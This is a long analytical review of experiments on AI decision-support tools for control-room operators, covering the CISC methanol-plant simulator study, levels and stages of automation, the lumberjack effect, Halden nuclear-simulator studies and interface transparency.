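The methanol tank and its faults come from an experiment by CISC (Collaborative Intelligence for Safety-Critical Systems), an EU-funded research project. The experiment is one of the few to test how an AI adviser affects operators' awareness as well as their speed in a plant control-room simulator. The team has described it in several papers, whose accounts sometimes conflict. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) gives the full design.

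The simulated plant makes formaldehyde from methanol and air. It has six sections and 80 alarms, some of them deliberate nuisance alarms, and the operator works at three screens. The 92 volunteers were mostly master's students in chemical engineering at Politecnico di Torino, with some doctoral students, professors and outsiders. Each worked alone in one of four set-ups:

- Group 1 had procedures on paper and alarms without priorities, all in white.
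- Group 2 had procedures on paper and alarms coloured by priority.
- Group 3 had the coloured alarms and procedures on screen.
- Group 4 had everything that group 3 had, plus AI recommendations.

After about an hour of training, all participants faced the same three faults in the same order, for 15 to 18 minutes each: the failed pressure controller on the tank, the lost nitrogen supply, and the failed temperature controller with its alarm flood. They wore eye-tracking glasses and a smartwatch, and the simulator logged their actions. The researchers asked three SPAM questions during each fault, and the participants filled in NASA-TLX and SART afterwards.

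The AI tool combined two models. One was a dynamic influence diagram, a probabilistic model of causes that also includes the operator's possible actions and the cost of each outcome, and that forecasts the plant ten minutes ahead in one-minute steps. Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making*, explain how it detected a fault. The model compares how likely the readings are separately with how likely they are together:

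conflict = log [ P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … / P(e₁, e₂, …) ]

A value above zero means the readings do not fit together. Suppose, in an invented example, that the controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time, the nitrogen flow is low 6% of the time, and both are true only 0.9% of the time. The ratio is (0.9 × 0.06) / 0.009 = 6, and its logarithm is positive, so something is wrong. The model then tests each fault on its list. If adding "the controller has failed" makes the value negative, that fault explains the readings and becomes the diagnosis.

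The diagram then recommended a range for each setting, and a second model, trained by trial and error on the simulator, chose an exact figure. For the first fault, the range was 4 to 7 cubic metres of nitrogen an hour and the exact figure was 5.6. If the exact figure fell outside the range, the participant saw only the range. The advice appeared in a box on the support screen as a short list of steps, sometimes before any alarm sounded.

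### Faster responses, similar outcomes

Mietkiewicz and colleagues isolated the effect of the AI by comparing groups 3 and 4, which differed only in the recommendation box. Reaction time runs until the first switch from automatic to manual control, and response time until the corrective action, such as setting the nitrogen valve to the right value. The table gives averages in seconds, with standard deviations in brackets.

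| Fault | Measure | Without AI | With AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure controller | Reaction | 276 (46) | 107 (131) | below 0.005 |
| | Response | 339 (150) | 259 (170) | 0.07 |
| Nitrogen supply | Reaction | 267 (80) | 63 (84) | below 0.005 |
| | Response | 361 (103) | 155 (169) | below 0.005 |
| Temperature controller, with alarm flood | Reaction | 190 (117) | 117 (56) | 0.14 |
| | Response | 788 (208) | 680 (226) | 0.08 |

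Mietkiewicz and colleagues give no effect sizes, but their averages and spreads imply that reaction times differed by about 1.7 standard deviations for the first fault, 2.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third. The first two differences are very large for a study of this kind. In both tank faults, the spread of reaction times with AI is larger than the average, which suggests that many participants acted almost immediately and a few took several minutes.

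Time was measured from the start of the fault, not from the first alarm. Participants without AI had nothing on the alarm list to react to until a reading crossed its limit, whereas the tool could point to the fault earlier. Part of the gain therefore came from earlier warning rather than quicker thinking, and a plain message that the nitrogen flow looked wrong might have produced some of the same gain. None of the four groups received such a message without a recommendation.

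Faster action made little difference to how the runs ended. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* covers the same comparison and ranks the outcome of each run, from a safe state, through air in the tank and a plant shutdown, to an overheated reactor. The two groups' average rankings were nearly the same. The simplest explanation is that most participants had enough time, so acting three minutes sooner did not change the outcome.

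The ranking is also only a rough guide to how well people understood the plant. *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios For Advanced Automation In Process Safety* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes a participant who meant to close a window but hit the emergency shutdown because both buttons were blue. This counts as a shutdown regardless of what the participant knew about the tank.

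Mietkiewicz and colleagues also report that the AI group had better "overall performance", with a clear difference on the first fault and a borderline one on the second. This grade ranks participants by how fast they cleared the alarm. The fastest quarter are rated optimal, the next quarter good and the rest poor, so about half had to be rated poor however well they did. The result therefore repeats the finding that the AI group was faster.

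### Lower awareness scores

The groups did not differ significantly on any of SART's ten scales, but they did on SPAM. The AI group scored lower on SPAM's first question (perception), its third question (projection) and the combined index (p < 0.005 for each). It also scored lower on the second question (understanding), but this difference was not significant (p = 0.09 to 0.14).

Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that the AI group relied too much on the tool, while people who worked through the full procedures took longer but learned more about the situation. This explanation is plausible and fits the eye-tracking data. Participants with AI looked more at the recommendation box than at the procedures, and they opened fewer of the plant's section displays.

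The SPAM scores, however, are not directly comparable because the two groups answered different questions. The researchers first asked participants without AI which of two alarms they would check first and why, but asked the AI group "What is the AI decision support system about?" For the second question, they asked participants without AI why the low-pressure alarm had gone off, and the AI group what the suggestion was about and whether it was clear. A participant could therefore know a great deal about the tank but summarize the suggestion poorly.

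Only the third question was the same for everybody. It asked participants what effect they expected their action to have on the plant, and why. The AI group did worse on this question too, which is the experiment's most convincing evidence that the tool reduced awareness. This level of awareness is also the most useful, because an operator who can't predict the effect of an action can't tell whether it is working.

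Three things weaken even this result. The researchers knew which participants had the AI, and they scored the answers themselves from 1 to 5 instead of timing them. They also questioned the AI group earlier, starting as soon as the second minute instead of about the sixth, so the two groups were describing different stages of the fault. Finally, a participant who corrected the valve after a minute had seen less of the disturbance than one who watched the pressure fall for five, so lower awareness may partly result from a shorter disturbance.

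SART found no difference between the groups, but this does not refute the SPAM result. Participants may not have known what they had missed, or the SPAM gap may come partly from the questions. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Freezing the simulation and asking both groups the same questions would have helped. Amazu and colleagues write in their paper on lessons that SPAM gave better insight than SART or SAGAT, but the experiment did not use SAGAT.

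Summaries of the experiment present the workload results more positively than the statistical tests support. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* reports a lower NASA-TLX index with AI but does not test the difference. Mietkiewicz and colleagues tested it and found no significant difference in the index (p = 0.21 to 0.59) or in five of the six scales. Only frustration was lower, with a p-value of 0.02 or 0.04 depending on the test, and neither would remain significant after correction for seven comparisons. They also report a lower heart rate in the AI group, but the difference was borderline (p = 0.05 and 0.09), the groups had 14 and 17 people, and the analysis did not adjust for each person's resting rate. These results suggest that the tool made the work less frustrating and may have slightly reduced the workload.

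### Trouble in the alarm flood

The advantage shrank for the third fault, which most resembles the situations for which designers want AI tools. The gaps in reaction and response time were no longer significant, and the test showed no difference in overall performance (p = 1.00).

It is unclear which group did better on response time. *Managing the unexpected* notes that the control-room operator could not repair this fault, so the team replaced response time with "survival time", meaning how long the participant kept the reactor from overheating or shutting down. Longer survival times are better, so if the 788 and 680 seconds in the table are survival times, the AI group did worse because it lost control sooner.

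*Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* reports that in the flood, the AI group's settings strayed further from the prescribed ones than in the tank faults, and the group's workload ratings rose. The tool's recommended cooling temperature rose and fell in a wave, so following it meant constantly adjusting a slider while alarms kept arriving. An automatic controller could easily track such a signal, but it is poor advice for a person with other tasks. The team proposes letting the system act by itself in such cases or leaving the disturbance to the operator.

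Observers also saw problems that have little to do with the quality of the advice. In their paper on lessons, Amazu and colleagues report that several participants did not notice a new suggestion at first, and that some skipped crucial steps while following one. The suggestion box and the on-screen procedure described the same remedy in different words, and participants who tried to follow both sometimes thought they conflicted and stopped using the AI. During the third fault, none of the participants followed a supervisor's instruction to concentrate on the reactor alarm alone.

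Many people in group 4 still preferred the procedures and turned to the AI when short of time. The comparison is therefore between people with and without access to an AI tool. The tool's effect on those who followed it could be larger, whether helpful or harmful.

### What the experiment can support

The participants were novices who rated their familiarity with control rooms at 2 out of 5 on average and received about an hour of training. An experienced operator already understands the plant and may lose less of that understanding by reading a recommendation, or may ignore the recommendation altogether.

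The analysis also treated the tool's advice as the ideal action and measured participants by how closely they followed it. Because no run included a false diagnosis, the experiment cannot show whether people trusted the tool to the right degree. It also cannot show whether lower awareness is harmful, since a participant who understood nothing would do well by following the tool. The similar plant outcomes are therefore reassuring only for a tool that is always right.

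Two small exceptions would have been worth analysing. On the second fault, the model first attributed the problem to the controller and identified the nitrogen supply only after a recheck ten seconds later. On the third, it first recommended adjusting the cooling water by hand, which could not solve the problem. In both cases, an aware participant should notice that the first step is not working. Amazu and colleagues observed that participants were often unsure whether their actions were having any effect, and that some abandoned the right procedure as a result.

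Everyone also faced the faults in the same order, with the alarm flood last. Tiredness and practice therefore affect its results in opposite directions.

Readers combining the papers will find inconsistent participant counts. In the design paper, Amazu and colleagues divide 92 people equally into four groups, or 23 each, but elsewhere give 20 per group. For the AI comparison, Mietkiewicz and colleagues count 23 people without AI and 25 with it. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* gives the same group sizes but a total of 47 rather than 48. The times in the table come from 21 people in each group. These differences are too small to reverse a gap of 200 seconds, but they could matter to a p-value of 0.05.

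The papers also calculate the indexes differently. The design paper takes the square root of the average rating for NASA-TLX and SPAM, while the two papers on the AI comparison use the plain average. A participant with SPAM ratings of 4, 4 and 4 therefore has an index of 2 in the design paper and 4 in the other two. For SART, *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* gives the formula "Understanding = Demand − Supply", which produces −4 instead of 19 with the figures from the worked example. This is probably a printing error, since the paper refers to the design paper for the details. Even so, anyone who reuses the data should recalculate the scores from the individual ratings. The same paper's abstract reports that awareness rose with the AI, but both awareness scores in its results are lower with the AI.

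The design paper also reports how helpful participants found the alarms and procedures. Group 1 rated the help it got in telling alarm priorities apart between 2.2 and 2.8, compared with 3.6 to 4.4 in the other groups. This is the clearest difference between the set-ups, but a low rating was to be expected because group 1's screens showed no priorities. The AI group found its on-screen procedures about as helpful as group 3 did. The paper gives the scale as 1 to 5 in one place and 1 to 7 in another. The team also filled in missing answers with the average, which makes the groups look more uniform than they were.

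The correlations need the most caution. *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* compares dozens of measures and discusses the pairs with a correlation above 0.4. At most 25 people answered the questions given only to the AI group, such as those on trust in the AI, and in a group that size a correlation that strong turns up by chance about once in twenty tries. The team applied a stricter threshold of 0.0019 to some of the results, which corresponds to 26 tests, but 26 measures form 325 pairs. The p-values also come from a t-test, which compares the averages of two groups and does not test whether two measures are correlated.

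Some of the correlations follow from how the measures were defined. Better overall performance correlated with faster recovery because the team graded performance by recovery time. The team also concluded that attending to the tool is associated with better awareness, because participants who acknowledged more of the AI's suggestions had higher SPAM scores. But two of the three SPAM questions for this group were about the AI's suggestion, so participants who had paid attention to it were bound to do well.

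Plant logs could help assess operators' comprehension on an ordinary shift, where questions and eye-tracking glasses are impractical. Plants already record which displays operators open and which valves they move. The CISC team trained a model on such data to recognise when a participant was heading for failure in the alarm flood, and reports 95.8% accuracy. The model predicts the outcome in one simulator, and the team says it still has to work out how the predicted failures relate to awareness. The link is not obvious, because operators may open many displays for different reasons. Amazu and colleagues saw participants without alarm priorities open more displays than they needed because they did not know which alarm was critical.

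### Judging the situation before seeing the advice

Amazu and colleagues recommend not showing the AI's suggestion immediately, so that operators use their own judgement first and ask for advice if they need it. They base this on watching participants, and the CISC experiment did not test it. An online experiment from 2023 came closer to testing this, but in a very different setting.

Srivastava, Lilly and Feigh (2023), in *Improving Operator Situation Awareness when Working with AI Recommender Systems*, asked people to play the commander of a spacecraft orbiting Mars who has to approve or abort the landing of a probe. Participants saw six charts of the proposed flight path, covering things such as speed, heating and landing confidence, and recorded their own verdict. They then saw a scripted recommendation from a "mission computer" and made a final decision.

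The researchers varied how much participants knew about the conditions before they saw the flight path. One third got no information, as with many AI recommenders in practice. Another third saw screens on satellite positions, dust storms and the entry angle. The rest saw the same screens and had to answer a question on each, such as which satellite was closest to Mars, to make sure they had taken it in. Within each third, half the participants also had to mark every chart as good, bad or maybe.

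Each of the two rounds had 90 participants, about 15 per combination, and each participant judged ten landings. In the first round, the computer was always right about the flight path. In the second, it was right 60% of the time and failed under a particular condition that participants had to discover for themselves, an element missing from CISC.

Srivastava and colleagues report that people who got the background information first made better judgements before and after seeing the computer's advice. They were also better at predicting when the computer would be wrong, and their trust matched its reliability more closely. Awareness of the situation helped most when the advice was wrong.

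Everyone in the experiment recorded a verdict before seeing the computer's, so the experiment does not quite show that operators should judge first. The groups differed in the information they received. The people who did worst had no facts about the conditions at any point, so the benefit could come from having the facts rather than from having them early. Another group would have to see the same screens after the recommendation to separate the two effects.

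The measure of shared awareness is also limited, because it was based on whether the person and the computer reached the same assessment. Agreeing with the computer means being right only when the computer is right. If it is wrong four times in ten, agreement can also mean that both made the same mistake, so the accuracy of the person's own verdict is the better measure.

The participants were members of the public with no time limit. Control-room operators are short of time, and much of the benefit in CISC came from the tool's early warning. Withholding all of the tool's output until the operator has formed a view would lose some of the 200 seconds gained on the nitrogen fault. The tool could instead show at once that the nitrogen flow does not match the controller's setting, but hide the diagnosis and the recommended valve position until the operator enters a first assessment or asks for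 help. The operator would get the early warning and still have to look at the tank. Neither experiment tested this arrangement. A test would need to ask every group the same SPAM or SAGAT questions and include some runs in which the hidden diagnosis is false.

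## How much the tool decides and how much it explains

One way to divide the work between operator and software is to show the readings at once and hold back the diagnosis. Designers can also let the software name the fault, pick the procedure or carry it out, and they can show more or less of how it reached its answer. Evaluations vary the degree of automation and the transparency of the tool more than any other design choices.

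### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied process operators, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automating most of a job can make the rest of it harder.

She first argued that designers automate because they see operators as unreliable and inefficient, but that designers make mistakes too, and these cause many operating problems. Designers also leave operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate, usually an odd mixture that consists mainly of watching the automation and taking over when it fails.

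Taking over from an automatic controller requires skills that fade without practice. An operator who adjusts the methanol tank's pressure by hand every week knows how quickly the tank responds. After two years of watching a controller do it, the same operator will probably overcorrect. Takeovers also happen when something has gone wrong, so they require more skill than routine control.

Diagnosis depends on knowledge of how the plant works, which people keep by using that knowledge and seeing the results. Bainbridge thought that the automated plants of her time relied on operators who had learned on manual ones, and that the next generation would lack this knowledge. Operators also need a picture of what the plant is doing now, which takes time to build. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process,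 but an operator who takes over in response to an alarm does not have that time.

Laboratory studies showed that even a motivated person cannot concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Plants therefore rely on automatic alarms, but it is then unclear who would notice a fault in the alarm system.

The next part of Bainbridge's argument applies most directly to AI diagnosis. A company installs software because it makes certain decisions better than the operator, then asks the operator to check those decisions. If the software weighs forty readings by rules that no person could apply in the time available, the operator can only judge whether the answer looks acceptable. Her last irony is that the most reliable automation gives operators the least practice, so it may require the greatest investment in training.

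This is an argument rather than an experiment, and its parts need different tests. Skills fade over months or years, so a one-day trial cannot detect the loss. A short trial can test whether operators get out of the loop, meaning they lose track of the plant because a machine has been doing the work. Most studies of the degree of automation test only this.

### Stages and levels

To compare how much automation different designs have, researchers usually rely on the scheme in *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000). It divides a task into four stages, any of which software can take over.

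| Stage | What software could do on the methanol tank |
|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Collect the pressure and flow readings and highlight the ones that are changing |
| Information analysis | Work out that the nitrogen supply has failed and that the pressure will reach its limit in four minutes |
| Decision selection | Recommend switching to the backup and slowing the pump |
| Action implementation | Open the backup valve and slow the pump |

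Each stage can have a higher or lower level of automation. For decisions, Parasuraman and colleagues used a ten-level scale that goes back to Sheridan and Verplank's work on undersea vehicles in 1978:

1. The software offers no help.
2. It lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out the recommendation if the operator approves.
6. It gives the operator a limited time to object, then acts.
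7. It acts, then tells the operator.
8. It acts, and tells the operator only if asked.
9. It acts, and its own rules determine whether it tells the operator.
10. It decides and acts without involving the operator.

Parasuraman and colleagues advised designers to consider first how a design affects the operator's workload, situation awareness, skills and vigilance, and then how reliable the software is and how serious the consequences of its errors would be. They saw a good case for automating the gathering and analysis of information, but warned against high levels of decision automation where a wrong decision could be disastrous.

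Later researchers combined stages and levels into a single degree of automation, which rises when software takes over a later stage or works at a higher level within one. Diagnosis is hard to place on this scale. Naming the fault is information analysis, but in a nuclear plant each abnormal operating procedure belongs to a particular fault, so the name largely determines what the crew will do. The UNIST interface, which shows the procedure number beside the diagnosis, is on the border between analysis and decision selection. The CISC tool, which recommended a valve setting, was clearly in decision selection.

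### Do failures hurt more when automation does more?

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey tested a version of Bainbridge's argument in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (2014), a meta-analysis of 18 experiments. They expected more automation to improve performance and reduce workload while it worked, but to do more harm when it failed. This pattern is called the lumberjack effect, after the saying that taller trees fall harder.

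For each experiment, they ranked the designs by degree of automation, ranked the results, and calculated the correlation between the two rankings (Kendall's tau). It runs from −1 to 1. Designs whose results did not differ significantly shared a rank. Suppose an experiment has three degrees of automation, and performance is significantly better with the lowest than with the other two, which tie. Two of the three possible pairs then run against automation and one is a tie, so

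τ = −2 / √(3 × 2) = −0.816

As predicted, more automation clearly improved routine performance and somewhat reduced workload, but worsened situation awareness and performance after a failure. The harm was most likely when the automation moved from analysing information to selecting actions. An earlier laboratory study involving two members of the team, *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), showed a similar pattern. It compared three aids and found that people had problems returning to manual work only after using the most automated one.

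However, only four of the 18 experiments used anyone other than students, as Jamieson and Skraaning point out in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*. Among those four, more automation improved the routine performance of airline pilots, worsened that of military personnel routing drones, and made no significant difference in the other two. One of those two, with air traffic controllers, had a correlation of zero on all six measures.

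The zeros are hard to interpret because the ranking method counts every non-significant difference as a tie. A small study that missed a real effect gets the same zero as a large study that ruled one out. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about the method, though they applied it to their own data.

### The Halden experiments

Jamieson and Skraaning (2020), in *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, tested the lumberjack effect with data from a 2002 experiment at Halden. Licensed crews in a full nuclear plant simulator used software to run a written test procedure for the plant's pressure relief system, either manually or with one of three degrees of automation. Situation awareness rose as automation increased, whereas the lumberjack effect predicts that it falls. Workload and performance after a failure did not change significantly.

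Slides by Jamieson and Skraaning (2018), in *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, give the statistics. For situation awareness, F(3, 63) = 2.68 with p = 0.05 and an effect size of 0.30. This effect size, partial eta-squared, is the share of the variation that automation accounts for after removing differences between individuals. It can be recalculated from the test:

η² = (F × 3) / (F × 3 + 63) = 8.04 / 71.04 = 0.11

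The published 0.30 comes from a separate test for a steady upward trend, according to a footnote in Jamieson and Skraaning's earlier article. The operators also rated how far out of the loop they felt, and these ratings rose with automation. For the ratings, F was 5.12, and the same formula gives 0.20, which matches the published value. On a like-for-like comparison, the ratings are stronger evidence for the lumberjack effect than the awareness scores are against it.

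Jamieson and Skraaning also reanalysed a smaller experiment on a French simulator. Automated procedures made routine work more efficient (F(2, 10) = 6.80, p < 0.014) but showed no effect on awareness, workload or performance after a failure. The gain in routine work seems to fit the lumberjack effect, but the test implies only six participants, too few to rule out the losses after a failure that the effect also predicts. The slides call the participants licensed operators in one place and mostly engineers in another.

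In a third study, from 2009, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to 50% power while operators stood by to help with failures. Jamieson and Skraaning expected this to put operators out of the loop. They searched the performance data, videos, logs and interviews, and process experts pressed a button whenever a crew seemed to have lost track. This left 17 cases in which operators were probably out of the loop and 127 in which they were in it. After studying the 17, they concluded that the expected performance losses were absent.

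### Why the results differ

In *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues raised five objections to the 2002 experiment. The most important is that the automation never failed. A valve in the pressure relief system stuck open, but the procedure software kept working. Software that helps operators deal with a stuck valve could well improve their response, so the result does not show what happens when the software itself gives a wrong step.

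Wickens and colleagues also objected to the awareness measure, in which operators identified the readings that were important in the current state of the plant, but not what those readings were. An operator can know that a valve's position matters without knowing whether the valve is open. They thought the measure partly tested general knowledge of the plant. Jamieson and Skraaning had already replied that the measure was sensitive to changes of scenario in other Halden experiments. That shows it measures something, but not that it measures what operators would need after a failure.

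The other three objections are that the experiment had no measure of routine performance, that Jamieson and Skraaning gave too little weight to the out-of-the-loop ratings, and that eight crews may have been too few. With eight crews each working under two conditions, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is at least about 1.2 times the standard deviation of the crews' differences between conditions, so a study of this size would usually miss a moderate effect.

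Some of the disagreement is about what counts as a failure. Skraaning (2024), in *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants*, separates elementary failures, such as a programming error or a loss of power, from systemic ones, in which the automation works as built but receives false readings, hides a fault or continues without detecting it. On this view, procedure software that continues past a stuck valve may also have failed. The distinction matters for diagnostic tools because their typical failures are systemic. For example, a classifier can work as designed and still name the wrong fault because the right one is not on its list.

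Jamieson and Skraaning's explanation is that complex work is fundamentally different from laboratory tasks. Licensed operators have years of training, and colleagues who can notice what they miss. This could protect them, and nothing in the meta-analysis rules it out. But neither the meta-analysis nor the Halden experiments tested licensed crews with a diagnostic tool that names the wrong fault. The lumberjack effect is well supported for students on fairly simple tasks, and whether it applies to nuclear plant operators remains an open question.

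Jamieson and Skraaning go further and doubt whether levels of automation are a useful idea at all. They reanalysed a 1998 experiment in which experts ranked six plant scenarios by how automated they were. They tried to reproduce the ranking from the number of automatic devices at work, how long the devices ran and how often operators took over from them manually. Almost any ranking was possible, depending on the formula. Airlines had similar trouble, and some gave up fixed levels because pilots combine autopilot features in ways that don't fit a single scale.

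This criticism is convincing for whole plants but weaker for versions of a single tool. If version A lists three faults and version B lists the same faults and recommends a procedure, B plainly does more. Evaluators can avoid the problem by describing what each version does instead of assigning it a level number, which adds little.

### Asking for consent

Many designs for plant software fall between advice and full automation. Under operation by consent, the software carries out each step when the operator approves it. Under operation by exception, it proceeds on its own, but the operator approves critical decisions and can step in.

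*Levels of Automation for a Computer-Based Procedure for Simulated Nuclear Power Plant Operation* compared operation by consent with operation by exception, the more automated mode, on an emergency procedure. The operators were students, and their workload was measured with NASA-TLX and a secondary task. The overall NASA-TLX score was 25.4 with exception and 22.2 with consent, a non-significant difference, but time pressure was significantly higher with exception (28.1 against 19.1). The students still responded to the secondary task about a fifth faster with exception.

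Both results make sense if the software sets the pace under exception, because the operator then has less to do but has to keep up. Similarly, a diagnostic tool that moves through a procedure by itself could reduce the operator's work but leave less time to ask whether it is the right procedure. All the scores are low on a 100-point scale, so the comparison is weak evidence about a difficult disturbance.

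The most recent nuclear experiment on the degree of automation concerns a steam generator, where hot water from the reactor boils a separate supply of water to drive the turbine. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Human-Computer Collaboration in Nuclear Control Rooms*, divided Rasmussen's decision ladder into levels of automation and combined these into schemes with different degrees of automation. They compared the schemes in a simulated task of controlling the generator's water and steam. Scheme D7, which works by consent, and scheme D8, which is highly automated, had the best combined effectiveness.

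This supports a fairly high degree of automation for a control task, in which everyone knows the goal. In diagnosis, the operator does not yet know what is wrong, and the comparison would need to be repeated with runs in which the software is wrong. A combined measure also depends on how much weight it gives speed relative to awareness, so the separate results for speed and awareness are a better guide to choosing a scheme.

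If D7 and D8 perform about equally well, D7 is the safer choice, since asking for consent takes little effort and gives the operator a chance to stop a mistake. This helps only if the operator can judge the proposal. After approving many correct steps in a row, an operator may approve the next one without reading it.

### Technicians led by an expert system

In *Human Interaction with an "Intelligent" Machine* (1987), Roth, Bennett and Woods studied technicians who used an expert system, a program built from an expert's rules, to find faults in a piece of electromechanical equipment. The program led the diagnosis, and the technician's job was to collect data for it. The program chose a test, the technician carried it out and typed in the result, and the program chose the next test until it reached a diagnosis.

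This worked as long as each case followed the path the designers had expected, but cases repeatedly departed from it. Some instructions were too vague to follow without knowing their diagnostic purpose. Some equipment behaved in ways that the rules did not cover. Technicians also made mistakes, and the program had no good way to recover from a wrong entry, so it kept using the entry in its reasoning.

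The technicians who did better used their knowledge of the equipment to interpret vague instructions, judged whether the next test made sense given what they had already seen, and noticed when the program was on an unproductive path. Those who passively followed the instructions were more likely to stay on that path until it reached a dead end. The program was supposed to make up for a technician's lack of expertise, but technicians needed expertise to use it well.

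The study was small, and today's tools differ from a 1980s program of if-then rules. They read the sensors directly, so an operator no longer types in every value, and a language model can explain its questions. Wrong information can still mislead them. If a valve's indicator shows "open" when the valve is shut, as at Milford Haven, a tool that reads the indicator will rule out a shut valve and look for the fault elsewhere, and so will an operator who only answers the tool's questions.

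Roth and colleagues concluded that software should be a resource for a person who remains in charge of solving the problem. For a control room, this would mean operators can give the tool their own hypothesis, tell it to disregard a reading they distrust, and see the results. They also need to see which diagnostic path the tool is following.

### Seeing into the tool, or through it

Transparency is the extent to which an interface shows what a tool is doing, on what basis and with how much certainty. *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency in the Operation of Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe, 2020) explains that the word has an opposite meaning in some fields. Human-factors researchers usually mean that operators can see the automation's goals, activities and inner workings. In remote control and computer networks, a transparent system is so well designed that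 it seems invisible, and people feel they are working directly on the task.

Both meanings describe reasonable designs. A car's stability control brakes individual wheels without telling the driver, and a display of its reasoning would only distract. But the same approach contributed to the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes. A function called MCAS pushed the aircraft's nose down when a sensor indicated that it was climbing too steeply. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual because it expected the function to work in the background. When the sensors gave false readings, the pilots fought automation they did not know about. Skraaning and colleagues do not conclude that designers should show everything, since the pilots' displays could also have overloaded them.

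Bye uses "seeing-through" in another sense, to mean explaining what an automatic system is for and the reasons behind its conclusions. He thinks this may be possible for AI even where its inner workings remain a black box. Skraaning and colleagues describe a similar middle option, attainable comprehension, in which operators get a simplified rationale that lets them justify a decision made by software they cannot fully understand.

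Operators have to read a diagnostic tool's output, but the message can direct their attention to either the tool or the plant. Suppose the tool reports a lost nitrogen supply. It could explain this with "The supply gauge contributed 62% of the score," which describes the tool, or with "Supply flow has been zero for 40 seconds although the valve is open," which describes the tank. The operator can check the second explanation against the gauges, and it remains useful if the diagnosis is wrong.

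Physics-based tools have an advantage over classifiers in explaining their diagnoses, because their reasons are facts about the plant rather than about the tool itself. PRO-AID, for example, bases a diagnosis on a heat balance that does not add up.

### What the transparency experiments found

Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, ran three experiments with licensed crews in a full nuclear simulator. In the first two, displays showed what automatic devices on individual parts of the plant were doing. These devices included controllers, interlocks (which block unsafe actions) and programs that switch groups of components on and off. This transparency seemed to improve human performance. In the third, the automation carried out whole procedures and had its own displays, and the benefit did not appear.

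Skraaning and colleagues cite the third experiment, the 2009 study of a plant start-up, as evidence that showing operators the automation can overload them and distract them from their main tasks. An AI diagnostic tool is more like the automation in this experiment than in the first two, because it too has its own panel and reasons about the plant as a whole.

But the two types of automation also differed in where their information appeared. Operators could read about a controller in connection with the component it controlled, while the procedure automation had dedicated screens. The operators were also unfamiliar with automation that ran the whole plant, and the experiment varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty as well as transparency. The result could therefore come from the type of automation, the position of the information, a lack of practice or the number of things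 that changed at once. Showing a tool's reasons beside the relevant gauges, and then in a separate panel, would directly test the effect of position.

Military research has followed a more formal scheme with three levels of display. The first shows the software's goals, the second adds its reasoning, and the third adds its predictions. Skraaning and colleagues reviewed the experiments and found that task performance and trust sometimes improved as expected, but effects on workload and situation awareness were patchy. For one study, they describe the effects on awareness as small but print them as 0.6 to 0.7, which would be very large, so the figures are probably 0.06 to 0.07. The studies were also hard to combine because researchers had built the same level in different ways.

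A wider review, *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, covers 17 experiments and finds an overall trend towards a benefit. The effects varied with the task, the kind of software and how closely the information was integrated with the main displays. The influence of integration fits the contrast between Halden's first two experiments and its third.

Some information can be given before the task, so that it takes no time during the task. In a simplified ship-collision task, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, told some participants in advance which features of the situation an imperfect decision aid used. These participants followed the aid's advice more often and performed better. Control-room operators could likewise learn during training which sensors a diagnostic tool reads and which faults are on its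 list. This result depends on how good the aid was, because following advice more often would be harmful if the tool were usually wrong.

### Charts, confidence figures and explanations against the clock

AI tools commonly provide explanations as feature-contribution charts, confidence figures and written text. All three mostly show the operator how the tool works, and they take time to read.

A feature-contribution chart shows how much each reading affected the diagnosis. One common method, LIME, makes many slightly altered copies of the current readings, runs the model on each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights become the bars of the chart. A long bar for the supply gauge means that the model's answer would change if that reading changed. It doesn't show whether the reading is abnormal or whether the gauge works. Because LIME alters the readings at random, the bars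 can differ somewhat between runs on the same case.

To use the chart for diagnosis, an operator has to find the reading behind the longest bar, compare it with its normal value and decide whether the supposed fault would cause that reading. A trend line with its normal range marked shows that comparison directly. The chart is more useful for spotting an absurd diagnosis, such as one based mainly on a reading unrelated to the tank.

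A confidence figure is quick to read but easy to misunderstand. A figure of 87% for "lost nitrogen supply" does not account for the chance that the real fault is missing from the classifier's list. The figure also depends on how the tool combines its models. If three models give a fault 60%, 60% and 10%, a tool that counts votes will diagnose that fault because two of the three favour it. Averaging the same figures gives 43%, and the tool does not diagnose the fault. An operator who sees only the final answer cannot tell that the models disagree.

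*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use, but automation confidence information does not* reports the finding in its title, which is a reason not to assume that a confidence percentage can replace an explanation. Calibration is a separate question, namely whether either one helps operators trust a tool when it is right and doubt it when it is wrong.

Written explanations add the most time. In the earlier invented example, a tool that was right nine times in ten cut the average diagnosis from 120 seconds to 67. A 150-word explanation from a language model takes about 37 seconds to read at 240 words a minute, which raises the average to about 104 seconds. The tool must then be right 77% of the time to save any time, instead of 46%.

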